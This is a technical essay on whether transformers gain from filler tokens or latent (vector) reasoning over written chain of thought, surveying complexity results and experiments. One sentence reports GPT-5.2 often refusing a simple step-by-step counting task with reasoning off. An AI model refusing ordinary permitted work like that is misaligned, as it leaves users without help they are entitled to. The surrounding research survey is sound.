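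In the first tests, filler tokens did not improve answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest written solution, and the commercial model it tested was no more accurate with them than without. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens. They trained a small four-layer model to decide whether any three items in a list of number tuples add up to zero, digit by digit, ignoring carries. With lists of 12 items, the model was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to chance, and 100% of the time after a row of dots.

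The method they describe needs little depth. Each dot's position adds up one pair of items, and one layer later the model checks every pair at once for a third item that completes it. The model learned this only when its training examples also included written solutions in the same pair-by-pair form. When the written solutions were sequential, with later steps depending on earlier results, the skill failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine training runs.

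The online post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* says that filler lets a model enlarge its layers, whereas a chain of thought lets it add layers. Theory supports this. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), padding the input with filler controls the width of the computation, and looping the layers controls its depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that what these padded models can compute depends mainly on numeric precision and depth. Once vector size grows with the logarithm of the input length, making the vectors wider doesn't let the models compute anything new, which is a problem for an argument based on vector width.

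The online post also expressed doubt that models would learn a general method of this kind by accident. Large models have since learned to use filler without special training, at least on short problems. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. DeepSeek improved from 21% to 24% when it had to add two remembered facts, and Qwen 3 480B did not improve at addition.

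To test whether the answer depended on the cache, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different value in the middle, and replaced the cached vectors at the dots in one problem with those from the other. The dots were identical, so the text did not change. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases. The other problem's answer rose from 236th place among the model's candidates to 15th, and in 6% of cases it became the model's answer. Most of the other changed answers were wrong for both problems. Still, these changes show that later positions read and use the vectors that sampling supposedly throws away.

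Filler helps even with equations that have to be solved in order. A commenter on the online post suggests that a step that normally takes many layers may fit into three if the model can spread the work over many positions, which leaves more layers for the next step. The measurements fit this explanation. With dots, DeepSeek's intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when it answered immediately, but spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore lets a model use its fixed depth better, but a long enough sequence of steps will still need more layers than the model has.

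### A chain of pointers

Two puzzles show how the width of the returning channel matters once a problem is too deep for a single pass. In the first, each of 1,000 numbered boxes contains the number of a box. Someone starts at box 1, goes to the box whose number is inside, and repeats this *k* times. The task is to name the box where they end up.

Each step depends on the one before, but the model only has to remember the number of the current box, which takes 10 bits and fits into one token. The model writes "417", the next pass uses attention to look up what box 417 contains, and the model writes that. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel et al., 2026) proves for an idealized model that *k* tokens are enough for *k* steps, and that each pass needs to look up only one earlier token. The top-layer hidden state may contain thousands of other bits, but none of them would help. If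 a forward pass is deep enough to follow several pointers, a model that reasons in text can follow them too and write down only the last one.

Answering without any intermediate tokens is much harder. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a transformer with *L* layers can't apply *L* functions one after another, a related task, unless its internal size exceeds *n* to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where *n* is the length of the input. This result describes how the difficulty grows but barely constrains real models. With two layers and an input of a million tokens, the threshold is about 1.06, which any transformer exceeds.

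### A shuffled deck

The second puzzle starts with a deck of 52 cards in a known order. The prompt lists a series of rearrangements, and the model has to give the final order. Researchers use small versions of this task to study how models track changing situations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that they do so because many other tracking problems reduce to rearranging five or more objects.

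A deck can be in 52! different orders, and log₂(52!) is about 226 bits. At 16.6 bits per token, one order takes at least 14 tokens, and ordinary notation, with one or more tokens for each card, takes 52 or more. Even the lowest packing estimate gives a single hidden state 830 bits, which is more than enough. A model that records the deck in text after each of 100 rearrangements needs at least 1,400 tokens. With latent feedback it might need 100 steps, if it can learn to write the whole deck into a vector and read it back correctly.

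This puzzle is close to the best case for the bandwidth argument, and small changes to the puzzle weaken that case. If the question is only where the ace of spades ends up, the model can follow that one card, whose position takes 6 bits, and the problem becomes a chain of pointers with one token per rearrangement. If each rearrangement only swaps two cards, the model can write down the two positions and the card now in each, which takes 23 bits, or two tokens. It can then use attention to find the latest note about any position it needs. Because earlier text stays readable, a model that reasons in text has to write down only what has changed.

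Even complete rearrangements don't have to be handled one at a time. Two successive rearrangements can be combined into one, and the results can be combined in the same way, so seven rounds of pairing reduce 100 rearrangements to one. The intermediate results could stay in the cache as vectors, without passing through any token. But a model may not learn to do this. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers trained on records of Python sessions that shuffled the values of variables learned the task only when the sessions printed the current values often enough.

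### When the token is too narrow

Suppose a problem takes *m* rounds, each too deep to share a forward pass with the next, and every round has to send *S* new bits back to the bottom of the stack. A model that reasons in text then needs at least

*m* · ⌈*S* / log₂|*V*|⌉

tokens, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with latent feedback could in principle manage with *m* steps, as long as *S* bits fit into one vector in a form that the next pass can use. For the pointer chain the two numbers are equal. For the fully shuffled deck, text takes 14 times as many steps.

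The token channel therefore limits reasoning when a large part of the state changes in every round, later rounds need most of it, and the model can't recover it from the cache with its remaining layers. If any of these conditions fails, the narrow token limits reasoning little. In the egg problem, for example, the only new thing to carry forward is "36". Premise 2 is too strong as a general claim about text, but it holds for some problems, where the narrow token affects how many steps the model needs, not whether it can solve the problem.

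A model may also need many tokens just to take in the question, so a long chain of thought doesn't prove that the returning channel is too narrow. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that, wherever the text is split in two, a transformer pass can use only a short summary of the first part and a fixed number of individual tokens from it. Under this assumption, deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros takes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the list's length. GPT-5.2 behaved much as predicted. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the lists grew to about 100 items. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the list's length.

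But the model only has to carry the running count from one step to the next, and that fits easily into a single token. The model uses its steps to read the list, so sending a wider vector back to the first layer would not obviously reduce the number of steps.

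## What step-by-step text already makes computable

Premise 3 is that a wider channel would let a model compute things it otherwise could not, or compute the same things in fewer steps. The first claim is hard to defend because a transformer (the layered design behind nearly all language models) that writes out its reasoning can already, in principle, solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Several groups have proved versions of this, and their proofs also help show when the number of written steps matters.

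The results concern expressivity, meaning what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. A large enough model could memorize the answers to any finite set of questions, so theorists study what happens as the input length *n*, measured in tokens, grows while the number of layers stays fixed.

### Why an immediate answer is shallow

Theorists sort problems by the circuits that solve them. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some bits into one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The number of gates measures the total work. The circuit's depth, the longest path from an input to the output, measures how much of that work has to happen in sequence. Each class in this table contains the ones above it:

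| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Is at least one of *n* bits a 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Are most of the bits 1s? |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates, with a depth that grows like log *n* | What order are five cards in after *n* rearrangements? |
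| P | An ordinary computer, in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*) | What does a given circuit output? |

The first three classes also limit the number of gates to polynomial growth. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰. Most theorists expect the other classes to differ too, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August survey (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), still lists even the separation of TC⁰ from P as an open question. Most claims that a transformer cannot do something without a chain of thought therefore rest on an unproved assumption.

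A transformer that has to answer at once is wide but shallow, because it processes all positions in parallel within each layer. To place such a model in a complexity class, theorists build a small circuit for each part of a layer and connect them. Attention is the hard part, because it averages up to *n* numbers, which requires majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has a fixed depth, and the model can solve only problems in TC⁰.

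This assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits used to store each value grows like log *n*. That is just enough to store a position in the text or a count of tokens (about 20 bits for a million). With a fixed number of bits, the model is even weaker. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that it can then solve only problems in AC⁰, so on long enough inputs it cannot tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

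Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. One task is to evaluate an expression with brackets, such as (3 × 12) − 5, using arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every value fits into one token. The other is to solve a system of linear equations. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can answer either kind of question directly at every length, unless the size of its vectors grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which a given model starts to fail, and for a deep model that could be far beyond anything people ask.

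With written steps, a very small model is enough. Feng and colleagues construct a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and vectors of fixed size that evaluates expressions of any length by rewriting them repeatedly, simplifying one operation each time. Four layers are enough for the equations, where the model eliminates one variable at a time. Feng and colleagues also extend the result to a general form of dynamic programming, which splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves each using earlier answers. One example is finding the fewest edits that turn one word into another.

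### One token per gate, or per machine step

In the most general version of the idea, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer writing *T* tokens can compute whatever a circuit with *T* gates computes, for any *T* that grows polynomially with input length. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only when *x*₂ is 1 and *x*₁ is 0 can use a NOT gate to reverse *x*₁ and an AND gate to combine the result with *x*₂. The transformer writes the NOT gate's output as one token and the AND gate's output as the next.

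A larger circuit works the same way. Each position encoding, the vector that marks a position in the text, here also lists the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two bits from earlier in the text, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes a 0 or a 1. Even if the gate is very deep in the circuit, the next forward pass can use its output from the first layer, because that output is now a token.

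The construction needs only a fixed number of bits per number and vectors whose length grows like log *n*. But it requires a different model for each input length, because the position encodings contain the circuit's wiring. Theorists call this a non-uniform result, which is weaker than showing that a single model can handle every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove a result for a single model by having it simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into cells. At each step, the machine reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves to a neighbouring cell and may change state. It can run any program that an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

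In the simulation, each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move for one machine step. The model never stores the tape, so to continue it has to recover the symbol under the machine's head from these records. Suppose the machine starts at cell 1, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. Attention adds up the moves (right, right, left) to place the head at cell 2. It then finds the latest record made at cell 2, which is the second one, and reads the B.

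For a machine that runs for *t* steps, the model writes *t* tokens and then the output. Merrill and Sabharwal summarize what follows in a chain of inclusions:

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

CoT(*t*) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves with on the order of *t* text steps. TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in that many steps, and SPACE(*t* + log *n*) contains those it solves with that much tape. A second upper limit comes from attention. Each position attends to all the earlier ones, so a computer can run the whole transformer in roughly *t*² + *n*² time.

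| Text steps allowed | What a log-precision transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order of log *n* | At most what a Turing machine solves with log *n* cells of memory |
| Order of *n* | Everything a Turing machine solves in order *n* steps, including the five-card problem, and at most what one solves in roughly *n*² |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly P |

The result in the last row was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. The simulation behind it makes some unusual assumptions. Attention must be "saturated", meaning each head spreads its weight evenly over only the best-scoring positions. A position may not attend to itself, and the model must be able to select part of a vector before normalizing it (rescaling it to a standard size). The upper limits hold without these assumptions.

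Later work has brought the theory closer to real models. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) simulate Turing machines with softmax attention, which language models use and which gives every position some weight. They let depth and width grow logarithmically with context length, which allows very low numerical precision. The standard 16-bit format would be enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Earlier log-precision constructions can fail at short lengths when numbers are rounded this way, even at 32 bits.

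### How little each step has to carry

In the circuit construction, each token carries one bit. Recording a step of a Turing machine takes slightly more. Universal machines, which can run any program, exist with as few as four states and six symbols. With a halting state and three possible moves, each step of such a machine has at most 90 possible outcomes, which take 6.5 bits to record. A real token could record two of these steps. So passing on only a few bits per step does not limit what a model can compute, as long as it can take enough steps.

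The simulation works only if the model can still read the whole text. Feng and colleagues prove that recurrent networks of fixed size cannot solve their two mathematics tasks in the same written format, although a transformer of fixed size can. A recurrent network carries a vector from each step to the next, which is what latent reasoning would add to a transformer, but a long expression doesn't fit into that vector, and the network has no attention to look back at the text. For these tasks, access to everything already written matters more than the amount of information passed directly between neighbouring steps.

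Brösamle and Eckstein also study a model that stops from time to time, writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. Its context needs to be only about as long as the memory the simulated machine uses, however long the machine runs.

Token size matters in one part of the theory. Li and colleagues show that a chain of about log *n* tokens adds almost nothing to what the model can compute, because a circuit of fixed depth can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. This is possible because the number of chains is polynomial in *n*, though very large. If each token carries 16.6 bits and the model writes log₂ *n* tokens, there are *n*^16.6 possible chains.

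However, the same argument would apply to a vector of fixed size. Feeding back 65,536 bits per step raises the exponent from 16.6 to 65,536, but the number of chains is still polynomial. The argument fails only if the vector grows with the problem, and the hidden state of a trained model doesn't. The larger exponent would matter a great deal on any real input, but a theory of growth rates classifies both as polynomial growth.

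Li and colleagues also studied whether widening a model's internal vectors helps when its output is still text. If the model can take any polynomial number of steps, it can solve no more problems with vectors of polynomial length than with vectors of length log *n*. But under a fixed budget, such as *n*² steps, the wider model can solve strictly more problems, so extra width can save steps.

### Is latent reasoning "strictly more powerful"?

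*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the claim that, in the limit of capabilities, neuralese is "strictly more powerful" than text reasoning. The weaker claim that neuralese is at least as powerful holds for latent feedback, because a model can ignore the vector fed back to it. Xu and Sato (2026) cite a similar result for looped models in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, but it covers only text reasoning without random sampling. They also describe sampling problems on which text should do better.

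For latent reasoning to be strictly more expressive than text reasoning, it would also have to solve a problem that text reasoning cannot. With no limit on the number of steps, no such problem exists among those that computers can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine can in turn simulate any latent reasoner with finite precision. Vectors of infinitely precise numbers might do more, but no hardware stores them.

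Text and latent reasoning can also solve the same yes-or-no problems when the number of steps is limited to a polynomial in the input length. Text reasoning can already solve every problem in P. Feeding back the hidden state doesn't extend this, because an ordinary computer can still simulate each forward pass in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes can't solve a problem outside P. If P differs from NP, as nearly everyone expects, neither kind of reasoning can solve every instance of an NP-hard scheduling or routing problem in a polynomial number of steps.

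This makes the strong form of premise 3 false for these idealized models, but the comparison is coarse because *n* steps and *n*⁵ steps both count as polynomial. For an input of 1,000 tokens, even *n*² steps means a million tokens of reasoning, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. Using a large model's whole forward pass to compute a single gate is also very wasteful. The constructions prove that text is sufficient, but not that reasoning this way is practical, and the remaining argument for latent reasoning is mostly about efficiency.

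### How many tokens some problems need

Theorists have proved that certain idealized transformers can't solve a few problems with a short chain of thought. The simplest of these problems is parity, which means deciding whether a string of *n* bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is to keep a running answer. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means "odd so far". Each token depends only on the previous token and the next bit of input, but the chain is as long as the input.

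Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that the length of any chain for parity must grow at least in proportion to *n*. In their model each attention head looks at exactly one position, the one with the highest score. The proof is a kind of sabotage:

1. Fix a small fraction of the input bits, chosen so that they attract the attention heads. Every value inside the model now depends on at most *c* input bits, where *c* does not grow with *n*.
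2. Suppose the chain has *T* tokens. Fixing at most about *c* × heads × layers × *T* more bits settles every token in it, and with them the answer.
3. If *T* grows more slowly than *n*, most of the input is still free on long enough strings. Flipping any one of the free bits changes the parity, but the model's answer stays the same, so one of its two answers is wrong.

A head that looks at only one position at a time can decide whether all *n* bits are 1 without a chain of thought, because it can search for a 0 and output whether it found one. Parity is harder because no small set of bits determines the answer.

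The proof counts how many input bits can influence the chain, regardless of how much information each token carries. Amiri and colleagues allow the vocabulary to be infinite. A hidden state at finite precision is effectively one symbol from an enormous vocabulary, so the same bound should hold for a model of this kind that feeds back its top-layer vector. For parity under hard attention, feeding back more information per step would therefore shorten the chain by at most a constant factor.

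Similar bounds hold for finding the middle digit of a product of two *n*-digit numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a path connects one point of a network to another. Each problem needs a chain at least proportional in length to the input, and known constructions come close to these bounds. Multiplication takes on the order of *n* log *n* tokens with a method based on the Fourier transform, compared with *n*² for the method taught in schools.

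Tomlinson and colleagues assume a limit on how much information can cross from one part of the text to another. They prove bounds on chain length proportional to input size for reachability and for finding three numbers in a list that add up to a multiple of a given number. Under their assumptions, however, parity needs no chain, because a single bit can summarize everything before any given point. Attention that averages over many positions can in theory also compute parity without a chain, since parity is in TC⁰. The number of tokens a problem needs therefore depends heavily on what a theory assumes is the transformer's main limitation. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would permit much shorter chains that training could also find.

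Unlike Amiri's bounds, those from Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the vocabulary grows no faster than the set of input symbols, so they don't rule out savings from wider tokens. For reachability, *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses continuous thoughts that follow many paths at once and need far fewer steps than the best method known for text.

In practice, models often write much more than these bounds require. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 reasoning tokens to find a matching triple among 101 numbers, and about as many to decide whether most of 101 bits were 1s. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to work in exactly 200 words, it almost always solved the triple and reachability problems at the same input size. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy fell as the inputs grew. Much of the length of current reasoning could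 therefore be cut while still reasoning in text, but a fixed word limit will fail on large enough inputs.

A model can also write fewer tokens by looping its layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model that simulates several machine steps internally and writes down only every *L*th state, which cuts the number of tokens by a factor of *L* without changing the amount of serial work.

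### What a model could do and what it learns

An impossibility theorem applies to every setting of the weights, including the one training reaches, while a construction shows only that a good setting exists. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, their upper limits therefore constrain what models can learn, but their simulation of Turing machines does not show that a model would learn to use its steps well.

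Some transformers can express parity without a chain of thought, but training consistently fails to find such a solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, that is all *n* bits. Earlier work found that transformers can represent such functions only at very sharp minima, where a slight change to the weights ruins the result, and training rarely settles there. Writing out the running parities removes the problem because each step depends on only a couple of tokens.

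In experiments, small transformers learned parity for strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote out every running parity, or only every second or third one, but failed when the gaps were larger. Writing dots instead of running parities helped far less, even with many more dots than bits.

Written steps could also help by giving the model more to learn from. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one group of models to write the intermediate results and read them back. They trained a control group to predict the same results at earlier positions, without ever receiving them as input. The control group had as much information about the task but no extra serial depth. On rearrangements of five objects, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while models that could read their own steps solved the task well even with few layers. Models that read their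 steps also did better than the control on repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, especially when the models were shallow. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰, the control did well at moderate lengths.

Brösamle and Eckstein checked whether more realistic theorems predict learning better. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that kept their context short with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, but models of the same size that kept the full chain failed beyond a certain length. The older theory suggests that more precise numbers would help the failing models, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Making the models larger helped, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theorems suggest. They warn that their result on regular languages, a class of simple patterns that includes parity, overestimates what transformers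 learn.

A model may not use a skill it has. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count 1s step by step, it often refused or immediately gave a wrong total, though it handles the same problem well with reasoning on.

Proofs about learning exist, but they cover much narrower cases. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a task in which a model combines input bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Training begins with all the intermediate results written out. At each later stage, padding replaces more of them, and another layer learns to compute the replaced results. By the end, the model computes them all internally, and the number of layers it uses grows with the logarithm of the number of written steps replaced.

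## What continuous thoughts can do in fewer steps

The other half of premise 3 is that a wider channel lets a model compute the same things in fewer steps. The theoretical support for this half is much stronger. Most of the proofs rely on superposition, in which one vector holds several candidate states as a weighted sum, so a model can follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. It is less clear whether trained models do this.

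### Searching a graph with sums of vectors

Zhu and colleagues study a search problem on directed graphs, which consist of nodes joined by one-way links called edges. The prompt lists the edges, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the start by following edges. The model has to identify the reachable one. Chains of definitions have this form, since "every dax is a wug" is equivalent to an edge from "dax" to "wug".

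Here is an example with seven nodes and six edges:

A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F, G→D

The start is A, and the candidates are F and G. The path A→C→E→F leads to F, while no edge leads into G.

A model that writes one node at a time has to choose between B and C straight away. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back, so the whole search might read "B, D, C, E, F". Breadth-first search avoids this choice by visiting every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. A continuous thought can do the same by adding vectors. If *a* is the embedding of A, *b* that of B, and so on, the thoughts in Zhu's construction are:

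*t*₀ = *a*

*t*₁ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) / √3

*t*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e*) / √5

*t*₃ = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* + *f*) / √6

The thought after *k* steps is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within *k* steps of the start, divided by the square root of their number to keep the vector's length at 1.

Two layers are enough to compute this. The prompt has a marker after each edge, and the first layer copies the edge's two nodes onto that marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a node already in the sum, and adds the node at the other end. From *t*₁, it attends to A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, so it adds *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. It gives little weight to E→F and G→D, because E is not in the sum yet and G never will be. B and C now count twice, and the low-weight edges still add a little of their end nodes. The rest of the layer removes everything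 below a threshold and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

To answer, the model compares the last thought with the two candidates. The thought's overlap with *f* is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and its overlap with *g* is 0, so the answer is F. The same weights work for every graph up to a maximum size. *D* thoughts are enough, where *D* is the graph's diameter, the number of steps between the two connected nodes that are furthest apart. In the example, *D* is 3.

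### How much this saves

The best method Zhu and colleagues could cite for a transformer with a fixed number of layers that reasons in text takes on the order of *n*² tokens, where *n* is the number of nodes. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, that would mean around a million tokens, compared with around ten continuous thoughts. Zhu and colleagues did not prove that text needs this many tokens, and they list proving any minimum as future work.

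The gap is probably smaller. If the text model's vectors are as wide as those in the construction, attention can average the embeddings of all the nodes written so far, which gives roughly the sum that a continuous thought holds. The model can use this average to look for an edge from a node in the sum to a node outside it. It then writes down the new node and repeats, so about *n* tokens should be enough. The seven-node example would take five tokens instead of three thoughts. By this estimate, continuous thoughts save many steps on broad, shallow graphs and none on a single long chain.

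The lower bounds from the previous section don't contradict Zhu's result, because they assume that attention can take in only a little of the text at a time. In Zhu's method, each continuous thought attends to many edges at once. The method needs both this broad attention and a vector wide enough to store the results.

The vector also has to grow with the graph. To keep nodes from interfering, the construction gives every vocabulary entry an embedding at right angles to all the others, which takes at least one dimension per entry. It also sets aside two more spaces of the same size for copying edges, so a vector of 4,096 numbers would cover fewer than 1,400 vocabulary entries. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular embeddings would fit into less space. Any packing still needs about *n* bits to distinguish the possible sets of reached nodes in a graph of *n* nodes, because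 almost any subset could be reached. At the 830 to 4,870 bits found in the packing experiments, one vector could handle at most several hundred to a few thousand nodes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on graphs whose answers lay three or four steps away. With continuous thoughts, the model was almost always right. Reasoning in text, the same model was right about 75% of the time and a 12-layer model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained thoughts resembled the construction. At the first thought, edges from reachable nodes had an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth, attention had narrowed to the correct path, whose edges scored 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable edges overall. The model learned to spread its search across paths even though its training examples contained only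 the correct one.

### Tracking several running totals

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz et al., 2025) tested how many candidates fit into a vector. Its method, CoT2, uses mixtures of token embeddings. The main task is related to subset sum, an NP-hard problem. The model puts a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1.

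A model that writes down one running total at a time has to pick a sign for the 2 before it has dealt with the 4. CoT2 can keep all the totals. If *e*₂ is the embedding of the token "2", its first two thoughts are

*z*₁ = (*e*₂ + *e*₋₂) / 2

*z*₂ = (*e*₋₃ + *e*₋₁ + *e*₁ + *e*₃) / 4

and it then writes the answer, 1, as an ordinary token.

Gozeten and colleagues control how many sequences of totals, or traces, the model learns to follow. They rank all the ways of choosing signs by how close the final total is to zero and keep the best *B*. The training target at each step is the average of the totals that these *B* traces pass through. With *B* = 1, the model learns only the correct trace, as in ordinary text. With four numbers there are 16 traces in all. The table gives accuracy for small two-layer models:

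| Numbers per vector | 1 trace | 4 traces | 8 traces | 16 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5% | 64.2% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 24 | 70.4% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

In the narrowest model, following all 16 traces was no better than following one. This fits a bound that Gozeten and colleagues derive. In the worst case, the vector's width must grow at least in proportion to *B* log(*v*/*B*) for *B* states out of *v* possible ones to be read reliably.

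They also construct a one-layer transformer that solves the task exactly by storing all 2ᵏ totals separately after *k* numbers. The storage doubles with each number, so a list of 40 would need room for about a trillion totals. When the numbers are small, many totals are identical and a better design could merge them, but in general the method saves steps by making the vector exponentially larger.

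In both sets of experiments, the text models learned to write only the correct path or the correct totals, so they had to guess at each fork. Neither group compared its method with a text model trained to write out the whole search, including dead ends. The results show that superposition works better than guessing when both get the same number of steps, but a longer search in text might have done just as well. When Gozeten and colleagues let the text model try each problem several times, it needed many attempts to approach what CoT2 achieved in one.

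### Parallel work and random sampling

Xu and Sato prove a more general result, which favours latent reasoning for some problems and text for others. They represent a computation as a network of small operations, each using the results of earlier ones. A text model can do one operation per token, so it takes as many steps as there are operations. A latent model can do all the operations on the same level at once, so it takes as many steps as there are levels. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, for example, takes a text model 1,023 steps and a latent model ten.

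The latent model has to be much larger to do this. In the construction, the latent model's parameter count grows with the total number of operations, while the text model's depends only on how hard each operation is.

To compare the two formally, they use the classes TCᵏ. These extend TC⁰ by letting the circuits' depth grow like (log *n*)ᵏ, where *n* is now the length of the input. With on the order of (log *n*)ᵏ steps, they prove that

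latent reasoning solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ

text reasoning solves only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹

If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which nobody has proved, latent reasoning can solve strictly more problems than text reasoning in the same number of steps. The result assumes that the models don't sample randomly, that vectors can grow polynomially with the input length *n*, and that each number has on the order of log *n* bits. It also allows a different model for each input length. Continuous thoughts need the growing vectors because thoughts of fixed size would face the same limit as text.

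Xu and Sato use "latent reasoning" to mean both continuous thoughts and looped layers, but their experiments use only looped models, which they found easier to train. The looped model was 99.0% accurate after six loops at deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a 32-node graph. The text model reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4% with four loops, compared with 82.5% for the text model with 64 steps. Each loop reprocesses the whole input, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation, though Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar on parallel hardware. These experiments support the argument for parallel computation inside vectors, but they don't test the effect of passing more information from one position to the next.

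Text has the advantage when random choices help, as they do in some counting problems. One example is estimating how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a logical formula. A *fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme*, or FPRAS, gets as close to the true count as the user asks, with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and the precision required. An FPTAS offers the same precision without randomness. For formulas made of alternatives, such as "(*x* and *y*) or (not *x* and *z*)", an FPRAS exists but no FPTAS is known.

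A text model makes a random choice whenever it samples a token, so it can run a randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS). In Xu and Sato's definition, a latent model samples only its output tokens and computes everything between them deterministically. They assume that some self-reducible problems, where fixing one part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, have an FPRAS but no deterministic equivalent (FPTAS). Under this assumption, text reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning can't in polynomially many steps. They prove a similar result for generating random solutions.

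This assumption is less secure than the one about TCᵏ. Most complexity theorists expect that any efficient randomized algorithm can be made deterministic with only a polynomial slowdown, and the usual precise version of that conjecture implies that every problem with an FPRAS also has an FPTAS. The limitation is also easy to fix in practice by supplying a latent model with random numbers. Latent feedback already includes random choices, because it keeps the sampled token. So this half of the result is mainly about random versus deterministic reasoning, and has little to do with whether thoughts are words or vectors.

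### Mixtures of tokens in pretrained models

A model can take a mixture of token embeddings as input without extra training, so researchers can test superposition in existing large models. According to *Soft Thinking* (2025), which proposed feeding back such mixtures, a model's probabilities spread over several tokens when it is exploring, and the mixture lets it explore those paths together.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The exact way to keep every option open would be to run the model on each possible token and average the predictions by probability, but the number of paths grows exponentially with each step. Averaging the embeddings first and running the model once is a linear approximation to that calculation. For two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it relies on

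model(0.6*e*₁ + 0.4*e*₂) ≈ 0.6 model(*e*₁) + 0.4 model(*e*₂)

Assuming this holds exactly, Gozeten and colleagues prove that averaging *K* sampled tokens at each step gives estimates about as accurate as *K* separate chains of text.

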